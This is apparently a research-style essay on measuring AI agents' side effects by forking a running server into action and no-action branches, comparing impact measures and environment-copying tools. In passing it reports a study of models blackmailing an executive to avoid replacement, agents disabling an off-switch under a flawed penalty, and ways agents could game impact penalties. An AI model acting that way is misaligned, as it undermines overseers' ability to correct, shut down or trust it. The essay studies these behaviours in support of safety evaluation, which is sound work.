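In all of these branches the agent stops for good. Another experiment replaces a single action with an empty command and lets the agent carry on. A capable agent tends to make up for the missing action, which makes it hard to isolate that action's effect. Suppose the agent issues the command that deletes the archives, and the harness runs `true` instead. The agent checks the disk, finds that no space has been freed, and issues the deletion again. At 14:15 the archives are gone in both branches, so the measured impact of deleting them is zero.

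Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected score when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy $\pi$. When the fork skips an action, we compare $Q^\pi(s,a)$ with $Q^\pi(s,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty command. Both values include the effects of everything the agent does later, including any second attempt at $a$. Stopping the agent removes those later actions from both branches.

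In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models' written reasoning in a test scenario where a model facing replacement can blackmail the executive responsible. They replaced single sentences of the reasoning with something different and had the model continue from there, 100 times per sentence. All types of sentence seemed about equally important to the outcome, but the models often came back to the missing idea later. When the researchers counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences that laid out a plan stood out, and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. A skipped tool call seems at least as likely to return as a replaced sentence, because the plan that led to it is still in the model's record.

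Macar and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing the idea each time it reappeared, and they counted how many removals it took. A harness could likewise block every attempt to delete the archives until the task ends. That would show what the agent does when it can't delete them, provided the harness also recognises attempts that use a different command or a short script.

Skipping and swapping do have their uses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used swaps to train a coding agent. They picked up to four steps in each run, restored the environment to that point, had the model choose a different action and let it continue to the end. The difference in the final test result became the training signal for the original action. On average it equals

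$$Q^\pi(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\big[Q^\pi(s,\tilde a)\big]$$

where $\tilde a$ is the alternative action. With the same hardware and training time, the agent solved 41.7% of a standard set of software problems, against 36.7% for one trained only on final results. For this purpose the agent's ability to recover belongs in the measurement, since an action matters less to success if the agent would have got there anyway. About 12% of the alternatives in a sample of 20,000 were immediately invalid, which makes them close to an empty command. They accounted for only 8% of the measured contrast in one analysis, as one would expect if the agent often simply tried again.

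Li and colleagues left out steps at which the model gave one action nearly all the probability, since there was no plausible alternative to sample. An evaluator looking for side effects needs to include those steps, because the action may be a harmful command.

*Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar design to measure the effect of a wrong action. One branch begins with a reference action and the other with a competing action, and both agents then continue freely for at most 40 steps. When both succeed, the paper compares how many steps they took. Step count is a sensible measure of a detour, but it would show no difference if an agent deleted the archives on the way and finished just as quickly.

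Stopping is the better choice for measuring side effects, but skipping helps evaluate safeguards that intervene only once. If the agent still deletes the archives in the skip branch, a filter that blocks only the first attempt wouldn't have saved them.

### Attainable utility needs working agents in both branches

Counting changed files requires nothing of a branch except that it reach the end time. Attainable utility is more demanding. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ as

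$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best score the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal from then on. They divide the sum by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, so that the size of the scores doesn't matter, and multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ before subtracting it from the task reward. An action that ruins every auxiliary goal then costs exactly $\lambda$. In most of their worlds the task was worth 1 and reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it every auxiliary goal, so agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished.

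To compute the formula, which contains a no-op, the evaluator has to run agents in the idle copy of the server. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to rebuild last March's order list. The idle copy still has the archives, but the evaluator can't tell from a list of files whether an agent could rebuild the orders from them, or how long that would take. The evaluator has to run an agent on the goal in that copy, run another in the copy where the archives are gone, and compare their scores. Each further goal, such as publishing a new product or resending a receipt, needs its own pair of runs from fresh copies, which multiplies the computation required.

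The results are also only estimates, because $Q_i$ refers to the best possible agent, and a real agent may fail in one branch through bad luck. Turner and colleagues could learn the scores in their small worlds over 6,000 practice episodes, but an evaluator with a server would have to repeat each run several times and accept some error.

The formula also has the weakness of skipping, because the agent is free to act again after the no-op. One test world has an off-switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the agent stays switched on. With the paper's discount of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, when it should be around 250. Agents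 that relied on this comparison disabled the switch.

Inaction rollouts solve this. If the agent stays idle for several steps in both branches before anyone evaluates the goals, it ends up on in one branch and off in the other. On a forked server, the evaluator can do the equivalent by leaving each branch idle until $T$ and only then starting the agents on their auxiliary goals. The evaluator can use the branches $B_0$ to $B_N$ for this, running an agent on each goal at least once in a copy of each branch.

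In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also assign two agents to each possible future task, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. Whichever finishes first waits for the other, and the reward is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of steps they need. An agent loses reward for making a future task harder than it would have been by default, but gains none for making it easier. The paper estimated the results of these hypothetical runs from what the agent had learned about its gridworld, but on a server the runs would be real.

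Even good estimates of attainable utility would miss effects outside the agent's reach, as Turner acknowledged in the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post on baselines (published under the username Vika). A vase breaking on the other side of the planet doesn't change how well the agent can do anything, so the agent's attainable utility stays the same. Counting changed records would catch such an effect if the copy included those records.

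### Delayed effects against offsetting

The stepwise baseline solved the problem of the vase on the belt, and for a while researchers considered it the best choice. But it discourages the agent from undoing any of its effects, including those people want undone.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to go to the shops. To leave the house it must open the door, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it. With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout includes the wind breaking the vase. The penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The inaction baseline always compares the outcome with a closed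 door and an intact vase, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

If the agent skips the third action and leaves the images on the shop's server locked, the step impacts add up to 251 instead of 451, so an agent trained to keep that sum low would learn not to clean up after itself. The whole-task comparison favours unlocking the images, with a penalty of 51 for unlocking them and 251 for leaving them locked. But it favours the wrong behaviour for the vase on the belt. With the vase counted as one object, the whole-task penalty is 1 if the vase stays safe and 0 if the agent puts it back to break. The sum of the step impacts is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it correctly favours keeping the vase safe.

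The two cases differ in whether the undone effect was part of the task. The task was to save the vase, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting out. Comparing two branches can't reveal this difference, so the information has to come from the task reward. Vika therefore proposed going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done, rather than once at completion. An agent that puts the vase back on the belt then stops receiving this reward as soon as the vase breaks. This requires little extra work from the designer, who has to specify what the agent should achieve in any case. On the server, it means checking that the 40 GB are still free at $T$, as well as at 14:05 when the agent reports success.

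If the reward can't take that form, her second suggestion is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. The saved vase then becomes part of the baseline once the agent is rewarded for it, but the open door doesn't, because opening it earned nothing. This requires rewards to be rare and to come only for finished work. It also requires inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end, because otherwise an effect already under way would enter the new baseline uncounted.

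Adam Shimi asked in the comments why not compare both outcomes with the present state. In Krakovna's example of a car approaching a red light, killing the pedestrian is a bigger change from the present than braking. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give agents a strong reason to resist shutdown, because an agent that is running now, and could keep running, would count being switched off as a huge change. For a server, comparing with the present would also bring back the rotating-logs problem.

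The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline, which seems right for measuring the whole task on a forked server. It needs only one copy, the agent gets credit for cleaning up, and a check at the end time covers the case where the agent undoes its own work. The stepwise branches are more useful for finding which action caused a difference that the inaction comparison has already revealed.

### Inconsistency over time

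In a comment under Vika's post, Armstrong also objected that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, as he thought the red-light example showed. An agent with this penalty would want its later self to act differently from how that later self will want to act. Before the car accelerates, the penalty counts the pedestrian's death as an effect to avoid, but once the car is moving, it treats the death as the default outcome and braking as a deviation from it.

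Constantly resetting the baseline isn't enough to cause the inconsistency. A stepwise penalty that depends only on the current and previous states is an ordinary reward function. An agent that maximises the total of such rewards may still plan to run the red light, but it will make that plan at the start and keep to it.

The inconsistency comes from deviation measures that depend on what the agent is able to do, as attainable utility and reachability both do. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the agent and $f$ the penalty. If the agent could give up one action $S$ in advance, its later penalty might change even though the world is otherwise the same:

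$$f(A, s_t, s_{t-1}) \neq f(A \setminus \{S\}, s_t, s_{t-1})$$

An agent may then gain by limiting what it can do, for instance by giving up a password so that its later actions make less difference to what it could achieve. The same can happen with the starting-state and inaction baselines.

The number of changed files doesn't depend on the agent's abilities, so step impacts based on it are consistent in this sense. But an agent can still get around this by changing the world instead of its list of actions. For example, it might make a folder read-only so that its own later command to delete the contents does nothing. Formally its preferences never change, but in practice it has limited what its later actions can do. This matters once somebody trains the agent on the penalty, but it doesn't affect an evaluator who only measures a finished run, because the agent never sees the score.

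Armstrong also concluded from the red light example that a penalty needs some understanding of what things mean, so that it treats a pedestrian's death as bad and a pigeon flying off the road as fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set in motion, including effects on pigeons, and that the deviation measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight. She expected reachability and attainable utility to do this without specific information about pedestrians, since a death closes off more options than startling a bird does. She later agreed that impact measures would probably need some knowledge of meaning, and thought agents might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

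## How a running environment is copied

Every branch in the procedure above starts as a copy of the server at one moment. If the copy lacks something, it differs from the original before the agent has done anything, and the evaluator may mistake that difference for a side effect. If the copy still shares something with the original, the agent's changes to the shared part appear in both branches and the comparison misses them. The evaluator therefore has to know what a copying tool drops and what it leaves shared. Some tools' gaps matter little when an agent is only trying out alternatives but a lot when the copy serves as a baseline.

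### What a faithful copy contains

Besides the files, a copy needs the data that each running program, or process, keeps in memory. On the shop's server, the database keeps recent records in memory, and the web server keeps customers' shopping baskets there. A process has one or more threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The processor's registers hold each thread's current position and working values. The process uses a number called a descriptor to refer to each open file or network connection.

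*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes BunshinFork, a tool that copies all of this for a whole container. BunshinFork freezes every process. While the processes are frozen, it records which process started which, along with their threads, descriptors, registers and pending signals, and takes a snapshot of the files. It then rebuilds the processes in a second container, where they have the same process numbers as before. It preserves connections between programs inside the container, such as the one between the shop's web server and its database, but closes connections to the outside, so each copy has to open its own.

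The freeze ensures that everything in the copy comes from the same instant. If a tool saved the database's memory at 14:00:00 and its files five seconds later, an order that arrived in between would be on disk but not in memory, a state the real server was never in. Even small omissions can matter. *Themis* (2026) presents a program that tests file systems by repeatedly forking an entire virtual machine. If a fork leaves out a single register, the memory returns to its earlier state but the register keeps a value from the wrong branch. The program forks only when no disk request is under way.

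The terminal and, for agents that use one, the desktop are also easy to forget. An agent's later commands often depend on the current directory, variables it has set and jobs it has left running. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, found that saving the shell process isn't enough to preserve these, because the shell also needs the terminal session it is attached to. If a container uses the host's display, its windows and clipboard are outside the copy, so BunshinFork runs the whole desktop inside the container.

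The Unix call `fork()` copies a process almost instantly, because the two copies share memory until one of them writes to it. But it can't copy a server, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TimeTravelContainer*. `fork()` duplicates only the thread that calls it, and it doesn't preserve process numbers or the relations between processes, so a program with several threads and processes would crash or hang.

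### When only the files or only the memory come back

A copy that contains files but no processes starts with none of the shop's programs running. Unless someone restarts them, no orders arrive and no logs rotate in the no-action branch, so at 14:15 the agent appears to have caused both. Restarting the programs removes most of the false differences, but it doesn't recover the customers' baskets or any job that was halfway through.

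Going back to an earlier state within one environment causes a different mismatch. Dong and colleagues point out that if a tool restores the files but leaves the processes running, the processes' memory still holds file contents that no longer exist on disk. If the tool restores only the memory, the processes work on files that have changed since that memory was saved. Suppose a database's memory goes back to 14:00, when the latest order was number 812, but the files on disk already contain order 815. The database may then write its next order over an existing one.

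DAPLab ran the same search algorithm on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with several copying tools. With Docker, which saved only files, the agent did about as well as twenty fresh attempts per task, which solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. A combination of tools that also saved process memory but lost the terminal session did worse, partly because it was slower and partly because the missing session confused the agent. With Waypoint, the lab's own tool, which saves the files, the processes and the session, the agent matched the success rate of the twenty attempts in under ten minutes. The experiment measured task success, not the accuracy of the copies, but it suggests that saving more of the state doesn't help if an important part is still missing.

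Under strict conditions, an environment can be copied from its files alone. *TenonAgent* (2026) restarts a sandbox this way only if each action runs as a fresh process and leaves no child processes running. Later actions may not depend on background programs, open connections or a live shell, and everything that has to last must be in designated folders. Many coding tasks meet these conditions, but a working web shop doesn't. If a task doesn't meet them, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running instead.

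### The main mechanisms

The simplest method keeps a list of the agent's commands instead of saving state. To return to a given point, the harness starts a clean environment and runs the commands up to that point again. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, call this prefix replay. It takes longer when there are more commands or when each command is slower. In Dong and colleagues' tests, returning to an earlier state this way took 14.2 seconds on average, about half of it for repeating commands and most of the rest for restarting the agent. Replay is also inexact, because timing, background activity and responses from outside systems may differ the second time. A worse defect for a no-action comparison is that the list contains only what the agent did, so replay leaves out other changes, such as orders that customers placed in the meantime.

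A container commit saves the container's changed files as a new image, from which Docker or the similar program Podman can start another container. This works well for packaging software and moving it to another machine, which was its original purpose. But a commit doesn't save the contents of memory, so it has the same faults as a files-only copy.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) writes the memory of a group of processes to disk, along with their threads, file descriptors and process IDs, and can rebuild the processes later. It doesn't save the contents of their files, so it has to be paired with a tool that does. Restoring requires special privileges on the machine. Each restored copy normally gets its own memory, even for data that never changes.

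Files are usually handled by a copy-on-write file system, which lets both copies of the environment read the same stored data and makes a private version only when one of them writes. Overlayfs, which is part of Linux, stacks a writable layer on top of read-only ones. By default, it copies a whole file into the writable layer even if only a few bytes change. Btrfs, ZFS and some configurations of XFS can share the unchanged blocks within a file, which avoids a large copy if the shop's database is one file of several gigabytes.

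A snapshot of a small virtual machine, or microVM, captures the most state. A microVM runs its own operating-system kernel, the core program that manages processes, memory and devices. The snapshot contains that kernel and all its processes, whether or not the agent started them. It has to be paired with a snapshot of the virtual disk, which Firecracker, a widely used program for running microVMs, doesn't take. But a full snapshot writes out all the memory, even if the agent has changed only a few megabytes.

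Published accounts disagree on whether E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, saves live memory as well as files. TimeTravelContainer's comparison of sandboxes lists it as saving files but not memory. Dong and colleagues, who ran E2B's software on their own server, describe it as saving both. The difference may be due to versions or settings, so evaluators would have to test the installation they use.

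Some newer tools share live memory between whole containers instead of going through the disk. BunshinFork does this with an addition to the Linux kernel. TimeTravelContainer instead builds on gVisor, an ordinary program that stands in for the kernel. gVisor represents processes, files and connections as records in its own memory, which TimeTravelContainer can copy without administrator rights. Forking a chip-design program that used 5 GB of memory took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving the design and loading it into a new copy of the program.

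### How long six mechanisms take

Xu and colleagues timed how long six mechanisms take to save and restore a snapshot. They varied the amount of changed memory from 0 to 2 GB and, separately, the amount of changed file data over the same range. Two of the mechanisms save files and memory together. Podman's checkpoint command uses CRIU and packs the container's files with the result, and the researchers' prototype, checkpoint-lite, pairs CRIU with overlayfs layers. The table gives the save and restore times in seconds.

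| Mechanism | Nothing changed | 1 GB of memory | 2 GB of memory | 1 GB of files | 2 GB of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | 0.06 | 0.76 | 1.45 | not saved | not saved |
| Docker commit | 0.42 | not saved | not saved | 5.10 | 6.92 |
| Podman commit | 0.84 | not saved | not saved | 7.94 | 12.91 |
| checkpoint-lite | 0.42 | 1.08 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.62 |
| Podman with CRIU | 1.66 | 9.92 | 18.15 | 14.74 | 26.65 |
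| Amazon virtual machine | 353 | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |

CRIU takes roughly 0.7 seconds longer for each additional gigabyte of memory. Checkpoint-lite's time grows at almost the same rate even though it also saves files, so a complete copy needn't be much slower than a partial one. Podman with CRIU also saves memory and files, but takes about 8 seconds longer for each additional gigabyte of memory. How a tool packages and stores data therefore matters more than how much of the state it saves. Amazon's cloud machines took almost six minutes with nothing changed, because they aren't designed for quick restarts.

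These figures combine saving and restoring, so they don't show how long the original must be paused. The length of the pause matters for a live server because a shop, for example, can't take orders while its server is paused.

### DeltaBox: pairing a frozen process with a frozen file layer

DeltaBox, the sandbox by Dong and colleagues, runs inside a microVM and avoids most of this work by checkpointing only what has changed. In the runs they analysed, one step by the agent changed on average 12.2% of its process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

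1. The agent's process finishes its action and comes to rest, with no half-written files and only one thread running.
2. The process calls `fork()`. The child stays frozen in memory as a template for later copies, and the parent carries on. In the background, CRIU also writes the process to disk, in case DeltaBox later removes the template to free memory.
3. DeltaBox makes the current writable file layer read-only and places an empty writable layer on top. If nothing has changed since the last checkpoint, it skips this step.
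4. It registers the template and the file layers as a pair. A checkpoint that fails before this point never becomes available for a restore.

To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches back to the recorded file layers and forks the template. The new process receives no command until its memory and files are in place.

Ordinary overlayfs can't change its layers while programs have files open, so the researchers modified it. Each checkpoint gets a number. If the number has changed since a process opened a file, the file system looks the file up in the current layers the next time the process uses it, and directs any writes to the newest layer. Otherwise, a process that opened a log file before the checkpoint would keep writing to a layer that is supposed to stay frozen. All 61 of the researchers' checks of the file layer passed, including cases with files that had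 been deleted but were still open.

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox and E2B on recorded searches for software repairs, in which the agent repeatedly went back to an earlier state and tried something else. DeltaBox took an average of 10.83 ms to save a checkpoint and 1.86 ms to restore one, while E2B took 1,072 ms and 425 ms. DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent is waiting for the language model, so saving them doesn't delay the agent, whereas E2B has to pause the whole machine.

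The same template can also produce several branches at once, each with its own writable file layer. Starting as many as 64 branches took between 0.55 and 5.1 ms per branch, which would be fast enough to make a no-action branch after every action.

DeltaBox's advantage over E2B comes partly from copying less. E2B saves a whole virtual machine, while DeltaBox saves a process and a set of files inside one. The fastest restores work only for a process with a single thread and no live child processes. For any other process, DeltaBox has to use the CRIU image. Restoring from that image took 9.29 ms in the tests, but the restore can't begin until CRIU has finished writing the image. Writing took about 350 ms per checkpoint in a comparison system where it was measured separately. An evaluator copying a database and a web server should expect times closer to these than to 1.86 ms.

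A bigger problem for a baseline is that all DeltaBox branches of a task share the same microVM kernel, network proxy and files outside the code repository that DeltaBox manages. If the shop's archives are in `/var/backups`, outside the repository, and the agent deletes them in the action branch, they also disappear from the no-action branch. The measured side effect is then zero, because the two branches still match.

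A shared kernel can reverse the result. If the agent starts a program that uses up the machine's memory, the kernel may kill a process in the no-action branch to free some. The no-action branch then looks damaged, and the action branch looks better by comparison. The proxy that carries the agent's calls to the language model is less of a concern. An idle agent makes no calls, so the evaluator only has to make sure that a reply already on its way reaches the action branch alone.

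DeltaBox therefore suits tasks in which everything of interest is in one repository. For the shop's server, each branch should have its own virtual machine.

### Planarian: freezing the whole container

Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, copies a larger part of the environment. It keeps the container's entire root file system on ZFS and saves every process in the container. If the shop runs inside the container, the copy includes its database, web server and scheduler, along with any archives on the container's own disk.

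Planarian takes snapshots between tool calls. It waits for any call in progress to finish, blocks new ones and freezes all the container's processes with a cgroup, a Linux feature for controlling processes as a group. CRIU then saves the processes' memory, and ZFS takes a snapshot of the files without copying them. Planarian marks the snapshot as usable only when every part has succeeded. Background programs may be frozen partway through a task, but their memory and files stop at the same point, so they can continue from there in either branch.

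To save time, CRIU can write only the memory pages that have changed since the last snapshot. Normally this stops working after a restore, for two reasons. The kernel marks changed pages, and every page in a newly restored process carries the mark. CRIU also won't build on an earlier snapshot if the process seems to have started after it, because Linux reuses process numbers and CRIU might otherwise combine the memory of two unrelated processes. A process restored by Planarian is a continuation of the earlier one, so Planarian clears the marks before the process resumes and changes the recorded time of the earlier snapshot to just after the process started. When it forks, it changes a separate copy of that record so that two branches never write to the same one.

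With 8 GB of memory in use, the first snapshot after a restore was 11 times faster than with CRIU's standard method. The procedure for a task of $N$ actions doesn't benefit directly from this speedup, because the evaluator never restores the original server and ordinary incremental snapshots keep working there. The speedup helps when the evaluator takes further snapshots inside a branch, for instance before starting agents on several auxiliary goals.

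Starting a branch is still slower than saving one. Planarian forked a container with 8 GB of changed files 61 times faster than Podman's full snapshots did, but a container with 8 GB of memory only 4 times faster, because it still has to rebuild the large process. The container shares its kernel with the host, and Planarian handles changes at remote services separately, without giving each branch its own copy.

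### StateFork, Shepherd and SPROUT

StateFork, also from DAPLab, is a common set of commands for building, saving and restoring environments. A developer can use it with Docker, Podman, CRIU, gVisor, Firecracker or Waypoint without rewriting the agent. The choice of tool determines what a snapshot contains. The same command preserves a running shop with Waypoint but not with Docker, so a report of a no-action comparison should name the tool used.

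Shepherd records an agent's run in a history like that of the version-control program Git, so that a supervising agent can return to any point and branch off. Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Shepherd*, state that a fork captures the files, the processes and the agent's own settings in one step. In their tests, a fork took 134 to 143 ms whether the container image was 42 MB or 5.8 GB, because Shepherd only adds a new file layer. Copying the larger image in full took 53 seconds. These timings are mainly evidence about files. There is some doubt about whether a fork also captures processes and settings, because a paper on a competing system describes Shepherd as saving only the agent's working folder. Before using Shepherd for a baseline, an evaluator should check whether a background program survives the fork.

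That competing system is *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains coding agents by restarting failed attempts partway through. After each of the agent's turns, it saves the agent's record of the conversation and all changes to the microVM's disk, including packages installed outside the working folder. It doesn't save the microVM's memory, and it restores a checkpoint by booting a new microVM from the saved disk.

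This is sound under SPROUT's own rules because its harness runs one command at a time and forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running at the end of a turn. On the shop's server, however, the database would restart from its files as if after a power cut, and a clean-up script that the agent had left running would be gone. If that script was due to delete more files at 14:10, those files would remain in the copy.

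### What to check before using a fork as a baseline

An evaluator can test most of these properties in a few minutes on a disposable copy of the server. The tests are worth repeating whenever the tool or settings change.

1. **One instant.** Does the tool freeze every process that can write, including those the agent didn't start? Have a small program write an increasing number to memory and to a file. After the fork, the two should agree to within one step.
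2. **All the files.** Put a marker file in the repository, in `/tmp`, in `/etc` and on every attached disk before forking. Each should be present in the copy.
3. **Private files.** Change the markers in one branch. If a change shows up in the other branch, that location is shared, and the comparison can't detect what the agent does there.
4. **Running processes.** The counting program should continue in both branches from the number it had reached. If it is missing or starts again from zero, the tool has lost the memory.
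5. **The shell.** Change directory, set a variable and start a background job before the fork, then look for all three afterwards.
6. **Open files and internal connections.** Fork in the middle of a database transaction. Each branch should be able to complete it without affecting the other.
7. **The kernel.** If the branches share one, give each a fixed limit on memory and processor time, and don't count on detecting changes to system settings.
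8. **Outside connections.** List the ones the tool closes, and make sure the copy can't send the shop's receipts to real customers a second time.
9. **Equal treatment.** Where possible, start both branches from the same snapshot rather than continuing one of them in the original. Then any connections that the copying closes, or caches that it empties, are missing from both.
10. **No difference at the start.** Compare the branches before either of them resumes. Apart from items that have to differ, such as the machine's name, the list of differences should be empty.

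## What the extra branches cost

A copy that passes all these tests can still be too expensive to use. The evaluator pays for four things: making the copy, keeping it running until the horizon, running agents inside it, and comparing the results. For $n$ copies that each run for $h$ hours, the total is roughly

$$C = n\,(c_{\text{copy}} + h\,c_{\text{run}} + r\,c_{\text{agent}} + c_{\text{diff}})$$

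Here $c_{\text{copy}}$ is the cost of one copy, $c_{\text{run}}$ the cost of keeping it alive for an hour, $c_{\text{agent}}$ the cost of one agent run and $c_{\text{diff}}$ the cost of one comparison. The number of agent runs per copy, $r$, is zero for a no-action branch, so the branch needs no calls to the language model and mainly takes time.

### Fifty actions on the shop's server

Suppose the agent takes 50 actions to free disk space, and the evaluator wants to know the impact of each one. The stepwise procedure needs 50 copies, or 51 branches including the original. Based on Dong and colleagues' timings, saving and restoring 50 times takes about 0.6 seconds with DeltaBox and 75 seconds with E2B.

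If 51 branches stay alive for the twelve hours until the backup, they use 612 sandbox-hours, where a sandbox-hour is one environment running for one hour. The original would have run anyway and accounts for 12 of those hours, so the 50 copies add 600. A single fork at the start adds 12.

| | Copying with DeltaBox | Copying with E2B | Added sandbox-hours, 12-hour horizon | Added sandbox-hours, 15-minute horizon |
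|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fork at the start | 0.01 s | 1.5 s | 12 | 0.25 |
| A copy for each of 50 actions | 0.6 s | 75 s | 600 | 12.5 |

Switching from E2B to DeltaBox saves 74 seconds of copying. Even if copying took no time, running the fifty copies would still take 600 hours in total, so faster snapshots do little to shorten a long-horizon measurement.

Even when the agent does nothing, the database, web server and scheduler keep running in every branch and using memory. Dong and colleagues gave each of their virtual machines 8 GB, and 51 machines of that size would reserve 408 GB. Sharing memory between copies helps at first, but the copies can share less as the branches diverge. When DeltaBox kept every old copy during a search, its memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. Those copies were frozen, and running copies would diverge faster.

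The evaluator doesn't need to run the no-action branch in environments where only the agent causes changes. SPROUT's harness, for instance, forbids background processes. If nothing else in the machine changes files either, the no-action branch has the same files at the horizon as at the fork, so the evaluator can leave the snapshot on disk. Many coding tasks are like this, but the web shop isn't.

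Copying also gets slower when many sandboxes share one host. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides when a sandbox needs saving. In its tests, CRIU took 1.3 seconds to save the memory of 16 sandboxes at once at 128 MB each, and 47 seconds for 64 sandboxes at 1 GB each. With 96 sandboxes on a host, saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. The time for a hundred agents tested in parallel therefore can't be estimated just by multiplying the time for one copy.

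### Agent runs and comparisons

Measuring attainable utility makes $r$ large because the evaluator has to run agents on auxiliary goals in every branch. Five goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. With five goals and four repetitions of each, 51 branches need 1,020 agent runs.

In SPROUT's experiments on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 53 steps and 3.1 million tokens per task, based on totals Liu and colleagues report. At that rate, 1,020 runs would use about 3.2 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as the task under evaluation. Resending a receipt should take far fewer steps than a DeepSWE task, so the actual token count may be much lower. Measuring attainable utility only in the first and last branches would cut the number of runs to 40.

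Comparing files takes little compute by contrast. If the copies use a copy-on-write file system, the comparison tool only has to look at files that have changed. Judging the differences takes longer. A person who spends two minutes on each list of differences would need an hour and 40 minutes for 50 lists. A language model could read them instead, but then the evaluator would have to pay for more model calls.

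### What Counterfactual Rollout Replay spent on forks

The closest system with a detailed published account of its overhead is Counterfactual Rollout Replay, which Li and colleagues built to train coding agents. It compares one action with another rather than with inaction, but it has the same four kinds of overhead.

The agent's task is to fix a bug in a code repository. It scores 1 if the final code passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if not. GRPO, the ordinary training method, has the model attempt each task several times, in this case eight. Every step of an attempt gets the same credit, which is that attempt's score minus the average score of the eight, so the step that located the bug gets no more credit than a pointless step in the same attempt.

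Counterfactual Rollout Replay uses the swaps described earlier to give separate credit to up to four steps in each attempt. The credit for an action is the original attempt's score minus the score of the fork in which the model had to choose a different action. Each fork runs until the agent submits a fix or reaches 50 turns.

The model still trains on the original attempt, even if the fork did better. In one example, the agent had to fix a numerical error. On its third turn it read the test file, which led it to the right constant, and it solved the task. In the fork it read the documentation instead, never found the constant and failed, so the third turn got a credit of 1. Li and colleagues caution that a single pair like this doesn't establish what the action caused, since chance affects both continuations.

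A full training run for a model with 14 billion parameters, on eight H100 graphics processors, took 321 H100-hours: 164 for the original attempts, 133 for forks and 24 for updating the model. Ordinary training with the same number of attempts took 188 H100-hours.

Forking also increased the time for each batch of 64 attempts from 100.1 seconds to 170.9, a factor of 1.71. Creating the forks added 36.2 seconds, continuing them added 28.1 and testing the results added 6.3. Creating the forks hardly matters on the shop's server, but it took the largest share of the added time here because these branches are short. They end when the agent finishes, and the model wrote an average of roughly 440 tokens in each, compared with about 3,200 in a full attempt. A no-action version would avoid the model calls included in the 28.1 seconds but might have to keep each branch running for hours.

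The forks were worth the time they took in this setting. In the same 40 hours, the agent trained with forks completed 24,000 attempts, compared with 37,824 for the agent trained without them. It still solved more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 41.7% against 36.7%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the gain came simply from having extra attempts to learn from. In a smaller experiment with 48 H100-hours per method, they used the same kind of forks to replace an attempt whenever a fork did better. That agent solved 34.4%, compared with 33.3% without forks and 36.2% when the forks served as comparisons, so most of the gain came from the comparison.

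The result depends on how much forks cost. Li and colleagues kept the budget at 48 H100-hours and multiplied the cost of saving, restoring and replaying:

| Cost of forks | Attempts completed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | about 6,000 | 36.2% |
| Doubled | about 4,312 | 34.8% |
| Quadrupled | about 2,760 | 33.2% |
| No forks | | 33.4% |

The advantage disappears when each fork uses between two and four times the measured resources. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact break-even point is uncertain. Under the formula that Li and colleagues fitted to these runs, forks take up 39% of the budget at their measured resource use and 72% at four times that. A slow copying tool can therefore cancel the method's advantage when branches are short.

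### Copying only after something has changed

The most obvious way to reduce the running time is to skip the copies for actions that only read. In Wu and colleagues' recordings of agents, more than 75% of turns changed nothing that a later turn might need. If the same were true of the 50 actions on the shop's server, 12 or 13 copies would be enough, and the added running time would fall from 600 sandbox-hours to about 150.

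Those actions are hard to recognise. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls that Wu and colleagues recorded, and a command such as `python clean.py` could do anything. Syntax rarely helps to identify them, since only 5.3% of the shell commands redirected output and 1.0% started a background job.

DeltaBox has an optional mode that skips the full checkpoint only if every command in the action is on a list of safe commands, such as `cat` and `grep`, and nothing writes to a file. In one test, this condition held for 77% of checkpoints. Crab instead monitors the operating system for changes to files, processes and memory, and determines after the turn whether a checkpoint is needed. That is early enough for a no-action comparison. If an action has changed nothing, the copy made before it can also serve as the baseline for the next action.

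When Wu and colleagues crashed each task once and restored it from Crab's checkpoints, every task recovered correctly, so the skipped turns held nothing the agent needed to finish its work. But side effects are often things the agent doesn't need. Opening the shop's mailbox can mark a customer's complaint as read on the mail provider's server, where Crab can't detect it. Searching the whole disk can slow the checkout for a minute without changing any file.

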